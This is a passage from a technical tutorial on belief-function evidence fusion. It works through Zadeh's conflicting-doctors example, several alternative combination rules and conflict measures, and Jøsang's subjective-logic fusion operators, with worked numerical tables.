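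Discounting can test this defence, because a small doubt about each doctor should remove the problem if the zeros cause it. At a reliability of 0.9, the first doctor's masses become 0.891 on {M}, 0.009 on {T} and 0.1 on Θ, and the second doctor's change in the same way. Before rescaling, meningitis and concussion get 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891 each, the tumour gets 0.0019 and Θ gets 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.1901, gives the last row of this table.

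| Reliability of each doctor | {M} | {C} | {T} | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.340 | < 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.057 | < 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |

The tumour ranks first only if the chance that a doctor is unreliable is below about one in ten thousand. No hospital has doctors that reliable, so the defenders are largely right about this example. But the table also shows why the critics worry, since someone who copies the doctors' percentages into a program probably won't realise that entering 0 instead of 0.001 changes the diagnosis.

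Dezert and Smarandache (2004), in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster’s rule of combination*, accept discounting when the analyst has prior information about reliability, but object to using it as a repair after the rule has produced a strange answer. They also reject the common advice to ignore the result when K exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, an analyst would accept a result at K = 0.6999 and reject it at 0.7001, and no theory determines where the threshold should be.

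Both objections have some force. An analyst who adjusts the reliability until the answer looks right learns nothing from the combination. But this doesn't rule out setting the reliability beforehand from the doctors' records. The exact value also matters little here, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the mass on meningitis only from 0.469 to 0.490.

Another suggested repair is to add "other" to the frame. Unless the doctors also revise their masses, the tumour still gets a mass of 1, because neither doctor has put any mass on a set that contains "other".

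### A circuit as a test

In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh’s Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the dispute by designing an electrical circuit with three lamps and two branches and asking which lamp shines brightest. The first branch alone sends about 32.5 milliamps through lamp A, none through B and 3.6 through C. The second alone sends none through A, 32.5 through B and 3.6 through C. As shares of each branch's total current, these match a milder version of Zadeh's example, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01.

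With both branches on, circuit-simulation software gave currents of 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9 milliamps through lamps A, B and C, or shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Dempster's rule instead gives lamp C a mass of 1, so Dezert and colleagues conclude that the rule does not match nature.

However, the circuit adds currents, so its shares must be close to the average of the two inputs. Switching on the second branch also changes which lamp is brightest, whereas a second doctor's opinion doesn't change the patient's illness. The circuit is therefore a good model for pooling two quantities, but it doesn't test how to combine two pieces of evidence about one fixed fact.

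### A source that has no effect

Zadeh's example needs an extreme conflict. In *On the Behavior of Dempster’s Rule of Combination* (2012), Albena Tchamova and Jean Dezert looked for an example that doesn't. They considered a frame {A, B, C} and two sources that are both informative and equally reliable. Source 1 puts mass x on {A} and 1 − x on {A, B}. Source 2 puts y on {A, B}, z on Θ and the remaining 1 − y − z on {C}.

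| | Source 2: {A, B}, y | Source 2: {C}, 1 − y − z | Source 2: Θ, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source 1: {A}, x** | {A}, xy | ∅ | {A}, xz |
| **Source 1: {A, B}, 1 − x** | {A, B}, (1 − x)y | ∅ | {A, B}, (1 − x)z |

The conflict K is 1 − y − z. Before rescaling, {A} has mass x(y + z) and {A, B} has mass (1 − x)(y + z). Dividing by 1 − K = y + z gives x and 1 − x, which are source 1's original masses, so source 2 has no effect on the result, whatever its masses. Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of source 1 and argue that it makes the rule dangerous in medicine and defence. The problem can arise even when K is small, so limiting the rule to cases of low conflict would not avoid it.

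They also describe the defence they expect. Source 1 gives C a plausibility of 0, so if we trust source 1 fully, we should remove C from the frame. On the remaining frame {A, B}, source 2's masses on {A, B} and Θ both become mass on the whole frame, and its mass on {C} disappears. After rescaling, source 2 is vacuous, because none of its evidence distinguished A from B.

Tchamova and Dezert call this reasoning fallacious because it treats source 1's exclusion of C as an absolute truth and revises source 2 to fit. Source 1 has only partial knowledge, so it can rule out C only as far as that knowledge goes. They also claim to prove that the whole theory contradicts itself. If each source could hold an absolute truth, they argue, two sources with K = 1 would hold contradictory ones. This shows that the two inputs cannot both be right, but not that the theory is inconsistent, because the theory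 never requires an analyst to accept both.

The objection about partial knowledge is better, but it concerns the masses, because a source with partial knowledge should not give C a plausibility of 0. The following table uses x = 0.7 and two versions of source 2 to compare Dempster's rule, the same rule after discounting source 1 to 0.9, and PCR5, a *proportional conflict redistribution* rule that Tchamova and Dezert recommend. PCR5 returns each conflicting product to the two sets that produced it.

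| Source 2 | Method | {A} | {A, B} | {C} | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on {A, B}, 0.8 on {C}, 0.1 on Θ | Dempster | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| | Dempster, source 1 discounted | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| | PCR5 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.6 on {A, B}, 0.1 on {C}, 0.3 on Θ | Dempster | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| | Dempster, source 1 discounted | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| | PCR5 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0 |

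Suppose C is a failing pump motor. If source 1 is a technician who has taken the motor off and run it successfully on a test bench, C is ruled out. Source 2's 0.8 should then have no effect, and PCR5's 0.47 could lead the team to replace a working motor. If source 1 is instead a vibration program that can only output "bearing" or "bearing or shaft", its zero for the motor only reflects its design, and ignoring source 2 would be a serious mistake. The masses are the same in both cases, so any combination rule gives the same result for both, and someone has to find out where the zero came from.

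The dispute continues in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (Aragão and Alcântara, 2024), which treats the example as an unsolved problem and proposes a new combination method. The paper defines the anomaly as any result that equals one of two different inputs, but this definition also covers the harmless case of combining a working sensor with a dead one. By the paper's own calculation, the new method still gives C a value of 0, even though source 2's strongest evidence is for C.

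### Measuring disagreement

The team needs to know how large a conflict is before choosing how to handle it, and K can be a poor measure of its size. Suppose two sources each put 0.2 on each of five answers. They agree completely, but the chance that independent draws from them match is only 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, so K = 0.8. Smarandache and Dezert give a similar case in *The SDL Combination Rule of Evidence*, where two sources both put 0.7 on one answer and 0.3 on another, so K = 0.42.

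K is high whenever each source divides its belief among incompatible answers, even if they all divide it the same way. K is therefore an unreliable measure of how much two sources differ, although it is the right factor for rescaling.

A distance measures the difference directly. The most common one comes from Anne-Laure Jousselme and colleagues, who published it in 2001:

d(m₁, m₂) = √( ½ Σ Σ [m₁(A) − m₂(A)] · [m₁(B) − m₂(B)] · |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ),

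summing over all pairs of non-empty sets A and B, where |A| is the number of answers in A. The last factor is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no answer in common, so moving mass from {bearing} to {bearing, shaft} counts as a smaller change than moving it to {motor}. The distance runs from 0 for identical masses to 1 for complete certainty about different answers.

| Pair of sources | K | Jousselme distance |
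|---|---|---|
| Two identical even splits over five answers | 0.80 | 0 |
| Oil sample (0.6 on bearing) and a dead sensor | 0 | 0.49 |
| Oil sample and alignment gauge (0.5 on shaft) | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Zadeh's two doctors | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The second row shows the weakness of using distance to measure conflict. A dead sensor does not contradict any other source, yet its distance from the oil sample is nearly as large as the alignment gauge's, which supports a different fault. A team that gives less weight to sources far from the others could therefore discount a working sensor because most of the others are dead.

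K and the distance fail in different cases, so it helps to check both. In 2006, Weiru Liu proposed that two sources should count as conflicting only when K is high and their pignistic probabilities also differ widely. Zadeh's doctors meet both conditions. The even splits don't count as a conflict because their pignistic probabilities are too close, and the dead sensor doesn't because K is too low.

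### Other ways to assign the conflicting mass

A team that has confirmed a real conflict can change where the conflicting mass goes. Let q(A) be the total product mass on A before rescaling, which is the numerator in Dempster's rule.

Many of the alternatives then have the form

m(A) = q(A) + w(A) · K,

where the shares w(A) sum to 1. Smarandache and Dezert point out that this formula allows infinitely many rules, since anyone can choose new shares. Dempster's rule divides K in proportion to q(A). These are the results of the main alternatives on Zadeh's numbers:

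| Rule | {M} and {C}, each | {T} | {M, C} | {M, T} and {C, T}, each | Θ | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smets | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Yager | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.4950 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Murphy | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PCR5 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

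**Smets's unnormalised rule** leaves K on the empty set:

m(A) = q(A) for non-empty A,  m(∅) = K.

The order of combination still doesn't matter, and a vacuous source still has no effect. However, the result no longer satisfies m(∅) = 0, and later combinations can never reduce m(∅). If ten sources all assign 0.7 to one answer and 0.3 to another, the rule puts 97 per cent of the mass on the empty set even though the sources are identical. With many sources, a large m(∅) is therefore weak evidence that the frame is incomplete.

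**Yager's rule** treats K as ignorance and adds it to the frame:

m(A) = q(A) for A smaller than Θ,  m(Θ) = q(Θ) + K.

This rule marks a badly conflicting result as unreliable, but it is not associative, so the result depends on the order in which the analyst combines the sources. Suppose a third doctor independently gives the same masses as the first. If the analyst combines the two contradictory doctors first, the result is almost total ignorance, and adding the third doctor then raises meningitis to 0.99. If the analyst combines the two agreeing doctors first and adds the contradictory one last, meningitis gets no mass of its own, concussion gets 0.02 and the frame gets 0.98. The analyst can avoid this dependence on order by multiplying all the sources' masses together before moving the conflict to the frame, which here puts nearly all the mass on the frame.

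Yager's rule also leaves the tumour in first place. If someone has to choose a single disease and divides the 0.9999 equally among the three diseases, the tumour gets 0.3334 and the others get 0.3333 each. But the result now shows how little evidence supports the choice.

**Dubois and Prade's rule** moves each conflicting product to the union of the two sets:

m(A) = q(A) + Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), summing over all B and C with B ∩ C = ∅ and B ∪ C = A.

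The reasoning is that if two sources contradict each other, one of them must be right, so the product of the masses on "meningitis" and "concussion" supports "meningitis or concussion". The R Project documentation gets the same masses by giving each doctor a separate frame containing only the two diseases that the doctor considered, then connecting both frames to the patient's disease with an "or". The plausibility is 0.99 for meningitis, 0.99 for concussion and 0.02 for the tumour.

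This is a sensible reading of the example, but it assumes only that at least one of the doctors is right, rather than both. Like Yager's rule, the rule of Dubois and Prade isn't associative. It also creates larger sets, so the answer becomes less specific as conflicts accumulate.

**Murphy's method**, which Catherine Murphy published in 2000, averages the masses first and then combines the average with itself by Dempster's rule. With two sources,

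m̄(A) = ½ [m₁(A) + m₂(A)],  m = m̄ ⊕ m̄,

where ⊕ stands for Dempster's rule. For n sources, the analyst combines the average with itself n − 1 times. Some papers, including Smarandache and Dezert's, use Murphy's name for the plain average, so readers should check which version a comparison tested.

The method is not associative, and a dead sensor can lower the combined belief. Suppose the oil sample puts 0.6 on a worn bearing and the other source is a dead sensor, which is vacuous. The average is 0.3, and combining it with itself gives a belief of 0.51. Dempster's rule would have left the belief at 0.6.

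**PCR5** divides each conflicting product between the two sets that produced it, in proportion to the masses that went into the product:

m(A) = q(A) + Σ [ m₁(A)² m₂(B) / (m₁(A) + m₂(B)) + m₂(A)² m₁(B) / (m₂(A) + m₁(B)) ],

summing over all B with A ∩ B = ∅ and leaving out any fraction whose denominator is zero. In Zadeh's example, the product of 0.9801 for meningitis and concussion comes from two equal masses, so each disease gets half of it. The product of 0.0099 for meningitis and tumour splits 99 to 1 in favour of meningitis. A vacuous source still has no effect. The rule is not associative, and it lets one source revive an answer that another has correctly ruled out, as with the motor on the test bench.

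Murphy's method and PCR5 give the tumour less than the 0.01 that each doctor gave it, because they treat the doctors' shared doubt as reinforcing evidence. The plain average keeps the value at 0.01. If the doctors based their doubt on the same scan, only the average avoids counting that evidence twice.

Smarandache and Dezert's own SDL rule divides K in proportion to the average of the two masses. It approaches the plain average as K approaches 1 and gives about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.010 here. They say one of its advantages is that it gives expected results. That is a weak argument, since examples can only show that the rule matches the intuitions of whoever chose the examples.

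### Recent weighting methods

Another approach changes how much each source counts and leaves the combination rule the same, or nearly so. An influential 2004 method by Yong Deng and colleagues replaces Murphy's equal weights with weights based on Jousselme's distance, so that a source far from the others counts for less. The method cannot help with Zadeh's example, because two sources are always equally far from each other and both doctors therefore get a weight of one half.

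Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, take the weights from the sources' records instead. Their program first sorts past cases into groups with similar masses. When Dempster's rule gave the wrong answer in a past case, the source closest to the truth gains credit. A source loses credit according to how much the fused result changes without it. For a new case, the program looks up the weights for the matching group and calculates a weighted average of the sources. It then mixes this average with the result of a rule like Dubois and Prade's:

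m(A) = (1 − e^(−κ)) · m_DP(A) + e^(−κ) · m_avg(A).

Here κ is a new measure of conflict that ranges from 0 to 1. The average gets most of the weight when the sources agree, and the more cautious rule gains weight as κ rises. Since κ cannot exceed 1, the average always keeps at least 37 per cent of the weight.

Li and colleagues designed κ to combine conflict between sources with vagueness within each source, so it can be high even when two sources don't disagree. It is 0.76 for the two identical even splits over five answers and 0.88 for two dead sensors on a frame of three answers. A high κ is a useful signal for caution, but a team that treats κ as a measure of contradiction will sometimes look for disagreements that don't exist.

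They tested the method on 16 public datasets from fields such as biology, medicine and geography, using three randomised decision trees as the sources. They compared it with eight belief-function methods and three gradient boosting programs, which build trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The F1 score, which goes up to 100, combines the share of a program's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

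| Method | F1 with three decision trees | F1 with seven different classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 85.78 | 78.43 |
| Murphy | 77.74 | 71.29 |
| Deng | 77.22 | 75.09 |
| Dubois and Prade | 76.20 | 71.23 |
| Dempster | 76.03 | 73.93 |
| Yager | 74.87 | 70.66 |

The best gradient boosting program scored 78.35 in the first test. The new method came first in both tests, but its lead over the best other belief-function method shrank from 8.0 points to 0.5 when the sources changed. The ranking of the older rules also changed, with Murphy's method scoring higher than Dempster's rule with decision trees but lower with the seven classifiers. In the second test, a simple naive Bayes program, one of the seven classifiers, scored 76.20 on its own, which is higher than any of the five older rules in the table scored when combining all seven.

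The cause of the large lead in the first test is also unclear. Removing the historical weights reduced F1 by only 2.75 points. A version that kept only the Dubois and Prade part of the mixture still scored 82.97, almost seven points above the separate Dubois and Prade baseline. That version and the baseline may differ in how they turn masses into a decision, but replacing the decision step in the full method lowered the score by only 1.16 points. The paper doesn't explain the rest of the gap.

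Li and colleagues also report that the method has a statistically significant advantage over every alternative, which requires a difference of 2.08 in average rank. But on three of their four measures, the average ranks they list put the method less than 2.08 ahead of LightGBM, one of the gradient boosting programs.

*Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning* puts more effort into the masses. Each measurement is a source, and the program scores how compatible it is with each answer x, from 0 to 1. Call this score π(x), with the best answer scoring 1. A low score counts as evidence against x, so the program puts 1 − π(x) on the set of all other answers and π(x) on the frame. Combining these pieces for every answer gives

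m(A) = Π π(x) for x in A × Π (1 − π(x)) for x not in A.

The sound classifier's plausibilities were 1 for the bearing, 0.25 for the shaft and 0.125 for the motor, so this puts a mass of 0.656 on {bearing}, 0.219 on {bearing, shaft}, 0.094 on {bearing, motor} and 0.031 on the frame. Only the best answer gets a mass of its own, so two sources that favour different answers usually still overlap.

The program then discounts each source by √(G·I), where G reflects how closely the source's probabilities matched the true answers in training and I is the mass not assigned to the whole frame. It then combines the discounted sources with ordinary Dempster's rule.

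The researchers tested the method on eight public datasets with 100 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves in turn as the test set. The method averaged 87.34 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 85.47. Of the twelve baselines, a support vector machine had the best accuracy, at 87.03 per cent, and AdaBoost had the best F1, at 84.47. Neither of these standard classifiers uses belief functions. When the researchers added random noise to the measurements, the method's accuracy was 73.68 per cent, against 72.64 for the best baseline.

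Most of the improvement came from the way the program builds masses:

| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.34 | 85.47 |
| New masses, no discounting | 87.02 | 85.10 |
| New masses, discounted by information only | 86.65 | 84.81 |
| Discounting, without the new masses | 83.09 | 81.16 |

The new masses added about four points and discounting about a third of a point. Discounting by information alone made the results slightly worse, perhaps because a source with most of its mass on the frame already has little influence. The new masses also reduced the average conflict between sources before combination, by 40 to 51 per cent on clean data and 60 to 74 per cent on noisy data.

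Tests like these can show that a complete system works well on a certain kind of data, but they are much weaker evidence that one combination rule is better than another. Dempster's rule starts at a disadvantage because it assumes distinct sources, and three decision trees trained on the same examples are not distinct. The new methods also learn weights from labelled cases, which the older rules don't use when they fuse the sources. Yager's rule is mainly meant to leave mass on "don't know" when the sources contradict each other, but accuracy and F1 give no credit for this because they require a single answer for every case.

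A fairer test would keep the masses and the decision step fixed and change only the combination rule. It would report results separately for high-conflict and low-conflict cases, and leave the same number of cases undecided under each rule. Even then, the rule that performed best would be the one that best fits how those particular sources fail.

### What to check, and in what order

When two sources conflict strongly, the team should first check whether the frame leaves out a possible answer. The oil sample puts 0.6 on a worn bearing and the alignment gauge puts 0.5 on a misaligned shaft, which gives K = 0.3 because the frame allows only one fault. If the pump can have both faults, the team should add "both" as a separate answer. The oil sample then supports {bearing only, both}, the gauge supports {shaft only, both}, and the 0.3 goes to "both", leaving no conflict. Dezert and Smarandache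 built a theory in which answers may overlap unless the analyst declares them exclusive, but for a small frame, adding the missing combination is simpler. The team should also check that both sources examined the same pump at about the same time.

Next, the team should check the inputs by listing every answer to which a source gives a plausibility of 0 and asking what evidence rules it out. A bench test may justify a zero, but a report form with room for only two diagnoses does not. If nobody can justify the zero, the team should move some of the source's mass to a set that includes the missing answer. The team can also try a small mass, such as 0.001, to see whether the result changes, as it would completely in Zadeh's example.

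The third check is whether the result depends on how reliable each source is assumed to be. The team should set each source's discount from its track record, preferably before anyone sees the fused result, and then repeat the combination with somewhat higher and lower discounts. If the leading answer stays the same across the plausible range, the exact discount doesn't matter. If it changes, the team should report both answers and the reliability at which one overtakes the other.

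The team should consider another rule only after that, and should choose based on what it believes about the remaining conflict. Dempster's rule fits if both sources are right and the truth lies where they overlap. Dubois and Prade's rule fits better if at least one is right but nobody knows which. Yager's rule fits if the conflict casts doubt on both, and averaging fits if the sources describe different samples of a varying quantity. If two rules fit what the team knows but point to different repairs, the team should take another measurement before repairing anything.

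## Choosing a fusion operator in subjective logic

In subjective logic, the analyst chooses the fusion operator at the start, whereas a team working with masses changes the combination rule late, after checking the frame, the inputs and the reliabilities. Jøsang argued in 2018 that no single operator suits every situation, so the analyst must understand the situation first. In his example, the weakest link determines the strength of a steel chain, but the average swimmer determines the speed of a relay team. Judging a relay team by its slowest swimmer would still be roughly right at a championship, where everyone is fast, so a few sensible answers can't show that a model fits. Much of the argument over Zadeh's example has consisted of exchanging examples of this kind.

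Jøsang reduces the choice to four questions. The analyst takes them in order and stops when an answer points to an operator.

| Question | Answer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| If two opinions conflict totally (K = 1), may the result be undefined? | Yes | Constraint fusion |
| Should fusing two equal opinions return the same opinion? | No | Cumulative fusion |
| Should a source that knows nothing affect the result? | Yes | Averaging fusion |
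| Should conflicting belief become belief in a set of answers? | No | Weighted fusion |
| | Yes | Weighted fusion with vagueness maximisation |

### Operators that count evidence

Cumulative, averaging and weighted fusion are arithmetic on observation counts. An opinion with u above 0 converts back into evidence by r(x) = W·b(x)/u. With W = 2, the oil sample's opinion, which has belief 0.6 in a worn bearing and u = 0.4, corresponds to 2 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 3 observations. The analyst converts every opinion into counts, merges the counts and converts the result back into an opinion.

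**Cumulative fusion** adds the counts. For two sources the total evidence for x is

r₁(x) + r₂(x) = W · [b₁(x)·u₂ + b₂(x)·u₁] / (u₁·u₂),

which converts back to

b(x) = [b₁(x)·u₂ + b₂(x)·u₁] / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁·u₂),

u = u₁·u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁·u₂).

The prior weight W cancels, so it doesn't affect the fused masses as long as every source uses the same value. Each source's belief is multiplied by the other source's uncertainty, which gives the better-informed source more influence. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) relies on this weighting to fuse three opinions about each element of a language model's answer. One opinion comes from a program that checks whether one text follows from another. When that program finds no evidence for or against an element, its uncertainty u is high and the fused result depends mostly on the other two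 opinions.

This operator fits sources that each made their own observations. *Opinion Update in a Subjective Logic Model for Social Networks* (Alvim, Knight and Oliveira, 2024) gives an example in which several people flip the same coin, and the fused opinion about its bias is based on all their flips. Jøsang suggests combining evidence from a fingerprint reader, a voice sensor and a face sensor to identify one person.

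The same sources can be independent for one question and dependent for another. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) uses cumulative fusion for annotators who label the same example, and notes that the uncertainty u tends to zero as the number of annotators grows. If the question is how people in general would label a photograph, each annotator is a new observation and u should fall. If the question is what a blurred photograph really shows, all the annotators rely on the same blurred image, so adding more of them can't remove the uncertainty caused by the blur.

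**Averaging fusion** divides the summed evidence by the number of sources. For two sources,

b(x) = [b₁(x)·u₂ + b₂(x)·u₁] / (u₁ + u₂),  u = 2·u₁·u₂ / (u₁ + u₂).

Jøsang's example is a jury. All the jurors have watched the same proceedings, so another juror adds no evidence, although jurors may interpret the evidence differently. A juror with no opinion is still included in the average and makes the result less certain. That suits a survey, where the result should reflect answers of "I don't know".

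**Weighted fusion** also averages the evidence, but weights each source by its confidence, 1 − u:

b(x) = [b₁(x)·(1 − u₁)·u₂ + b₂(x)·(1 − u₂)·u₁] / (u₁ + u₂ − 2·u₁·u₂),

u = (2 − u₁ − u₂)·u₁·u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − 2·u₁·u₂).

A vacuous source has zero weight, so it doesn't affect the result unless every source is vacuous. In that case the formula would divide by zero, and the result is set to vacuous. Jøsang recommends this operator for experts such as doctors who have seen the same case, where an expert with nothing to contribute should defer to the others. It also suits a large group of specialised sensors that are usually unsure but occasionally very sure, because plain averaging would dilute the opinion of a sensor that is sure. An overconfident source can have too much influence, because its low u raises both its evidence count and its confidence weight.

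*Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026), a paper on robots working alongside people, cites a short version of these distinctions from earlier work. Cumulative fusion is used for observations from separate periods, averaging for sensors that recorded the same outcomes, and a conjunctive rule for separate constraints. A conjunctive rule intersects sets, as Dempster's rule does.

### Constraint fusion

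Constraint fusion applies Dempster's rule to the masses and adds a formula for the base rates, which masses lack. If the sources have different base rates, the fused one is their average weighted by confidence:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ(x)·(1 − uᵢ) / Σ (1 − uᵢ), summing over the sources.

Jøsang thinks Dempster's rule suits preferences that a group has to reconcile and hints that are guaranteed to be valid, but not fallible beliefs about what is true, for which people have long used it. For example, two neighbouring phone masts that both detect a phone place it where their cells overlap. If the masts are far apart, the conflict K is 1 and the rule gives no result, which is a good reason to look for a fault in the system.

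His main example is two friends choosing a film at the cinema. Alice puts 0.99 on *Black Dust* and 0.01 on *Grey Matter*, while Bob puts 0.99 on *White Powder* and 0.01 on *Grey Matter*. These are Zadeh's numbers, and constraint fusion picks *Grey Matter* with a mass of 1. This is sensible for choosing a film, because each zero is a veto and *Grey Matter* is the only film neither friend has vetoed. If Alice would watch only *Black Dust* and Bob only *White Powder*, the rule would be undefined, with or without a third friend, and they would stay at home.

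As with Zadeh's doctors, a little doubt changes the result. In a second version, each friend moves 0.01 from their favourite film to "I don't mind". The two favourites then get 0.49 each and *Grey Matter* gets 0.015, so a higher base rate for *Black Dust* is enough to make it the choice. If a third friend, Clark, refuses to see *Black Dust*, *White Powder* gets 0.96. Jøsang finds all these results intuitive, and they are when the opinions represent preferences.

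*MERIT*, the system for staging liver fibrosis, uses two operators in sequence. It combines opinions from local views of the liver by cumulative fusion, assuming that each view holds only part of the information. It then merges the result with an opinion from the whole image by constraint fusion, to reach an opinion compatible with both. The second step is debatable because both opinions come from the same image, and under Jøsang's second question, sources with shared evidence would call for averaging or weighted fusion.

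### Three opinions under five operators

*Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) compares the operators on three opinions about one yes/no statement: (0.10, 0.30, 0.60), (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) and (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), all with a base rate of 0.5. With W = 2, the opinions correspond to 0.33, 2 and 7 observations for the statement, respectively, and 1 against it in each case.

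| Operator | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability | Equivalent observations, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 0.651 | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.721 | 9.33 and 3 |
| Averaging | 0.509 | 0.164 | 0.327 | 0.673 | 3.11 and 1 |
| Weighted | 0.562 | 0.146 | 0.292 | 0.708 | 3.85 and 1 |
| Constraint | 0.738 | 0.184 | 0.078 | 0.777 | 19 and 4.75 |
| Consensus and compromise | 0.629 | 0.182 | 0.189 | 0.723 | 6.65 and 1.93 |

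Cumulative and averaging fusion give the same ratio of supporting to opposing evidence, about 3.1 to 1, but averaging leaves a third as much evidence in total. The base rate of 0.5 therefore has more influence under averaging and lowers the projected probability from 0.721 to 0.673.

Weighted fusion gives the three sources weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The third source has 44 per cent of the total weight, compared with 33 per cent under equal weighting, and belief rises because this source is the most favourable to the statement. Each source has one observation against the statement, so that count stays at 1 under both weighted and unweighted averaging.

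Constraint fusion produces the most confident result. The sources had 12.33 observations between them, but the fused opinion corresponds to 23.75. The extra confidence comes from multiplying the sources' beliefs together when they agree, which doesn't happen when observations are simply added up.

*Consensus and compromise fusion*, an older operator that Jøsang designed for conflicting experts, works in three steps. It first keeps the belief that all the sources share, which is the smallest belief any source has in each answer (here 0.1 for both "yes" and "no"). It then combines the remaining beliefs. Each source's remaining belief in an answer is weighted in proportion to the other sources' uncertainty, which gives 0.18 for "yes" and 0.028 for "no". Products of contradictory beliefs go to the union of their answers, which on a yes/no question is the whole frame, so they add 0.048 to uncertainty.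 The product of the three sources' uncertainties adds another 0.048. Finally, the operator multiplies the combined remaining beliefs (0.18, 0.028 and the first 0.048) by 2.94 so that everything sums to 1.

### When cumulative and constraint fusion agree

Suppose the pump team fuses only the oil sample, which assigns a belief mass of 0.6 to a worn bearing, and the alignment gauge, which assigns 0.5 to a misaligned shaft. The two opinions correspond to 3 and 2 observations. Adding these observations gives belief masses of 3/7 and 2/7, and an uncertainty of 2/7. Dempster's rule gives the same numbers, since its non-conflicting products are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and it divides each by their sum, 0.7.

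This holds whenever two sources each back one answer and the answers differ. If the first source puts p on its answer and the second puts q on its own, both operators give belief masses of p(1 − q)/(1 − pq) and q(1 − p)/(1 − pq), with u = (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − pq). The denominators match because the conflict K is pq, so 1 − K and u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂ both equal 1 − pq.

The results diverge once the sources agree on something. If both put 0.6 on a worn bearing, constraint fusion gives 0.84. Cumulative fusion adds 3 observations to 3 and gives 6/8 = 0.75. For a yes/no question the difference between the two denominators is exactly the agreement:

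u₁ + u₂ − u₁·u₂ = (1 − K) − b₁·b₂ − d₁·d₂.

Dempster's rule adds b₁·b₂ to the belief and d₁·d₂ to the disbelief before rescaling, while cumulative fusion omits both products. If neither source is dogmatic, the two operators agree only when both products are zero. This happens when each source supports only one answer and those answers are opposite, or when one of the sources is vacuous.

The gap becomes very large with many sources. If ten sources each hold the opinion (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which corresponds to 5 observations for a worn bearing and 3 against, cumulative fusion gives a belief of 0.61 and constraint fusion gives 0.97. For estimating the share of worn bearings when ten plants have each inspected eight pumps, 0.61 is right and 0.97 is far too high. But if ten separate, fallible instruments have examined one bearing and each leans slightly towards "worn", it makes sense for their agreement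 to bring the belief close to certainty.

The two operators also differ when a source supports a set of answers. The vibration switch assigns belief 0.7 to {bearing, shaft}. Under constraint fusion with the oil sample, belief in the bearing stays at 0.6, and at the plant's base rates its projected probability rises from 0.84 to 0.88, because the switch's report is evidence against the motor. Under cumulative fusion, belief in the bearing drops to 0.31 and its projected probability falls to 0.80. Cumulative fusion treats the switch's report as several observed cases of "bearing or shaft" and assigns a quarter of them to the shaft. That is reasonable for estimating how often each fault occurs, but when diagnosing one fault in one pump, a report fully consistent with a bearing fault should not make that fault less likely.

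Jøsang's first question does not capture this distinction. The pump team would prefer always to get a result, so its answer to that question counts against constraint fusion. Yet its reports fit Shafer's coded-message game, because all three are distinct, they concern one fixed fact, and each keeps some mass on the whole frame in case it is uninformative. Jøsang's condition that the sources be totally reliable is also less restrictive than it sounds, because discounting can account for unreliability in the masses before fusion.

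*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) starts with a more useful question, what the input numbers represent, and then turns to how the sources are related. For example, averaging probabilities is exact when each number applies to a different possible case and the weights are the chances of those cases. The paper's simulations reproduce the probabilities it derives for each setting, but they assume that the analyst already knows which setting applies. A team choosing an operator should therefore decide whether it wants to estimate a frequency or judge a single fact before working through Jøsang's four questions.

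### Zadeh's numbers and the compromise

Jøsang applied the operators to Zadeh's two doctors, with equal base rates for the three diseases.

| Operator | Meningitis | Tumour | Concussion | Meningitis or concussion | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative, averaging or weighted | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative, then uncertainty maximisation | 0.485 | 0 | 0.485 | 0 | 0.030 |
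| Weighted, then vagueness maximisation | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.990 | 0 |

The three counting operators give the same result because both opinions are dogmatic. A dogmatic opinion corresponds to infinite evidence, which cannot be counted, so all three operators take a plain average instead.

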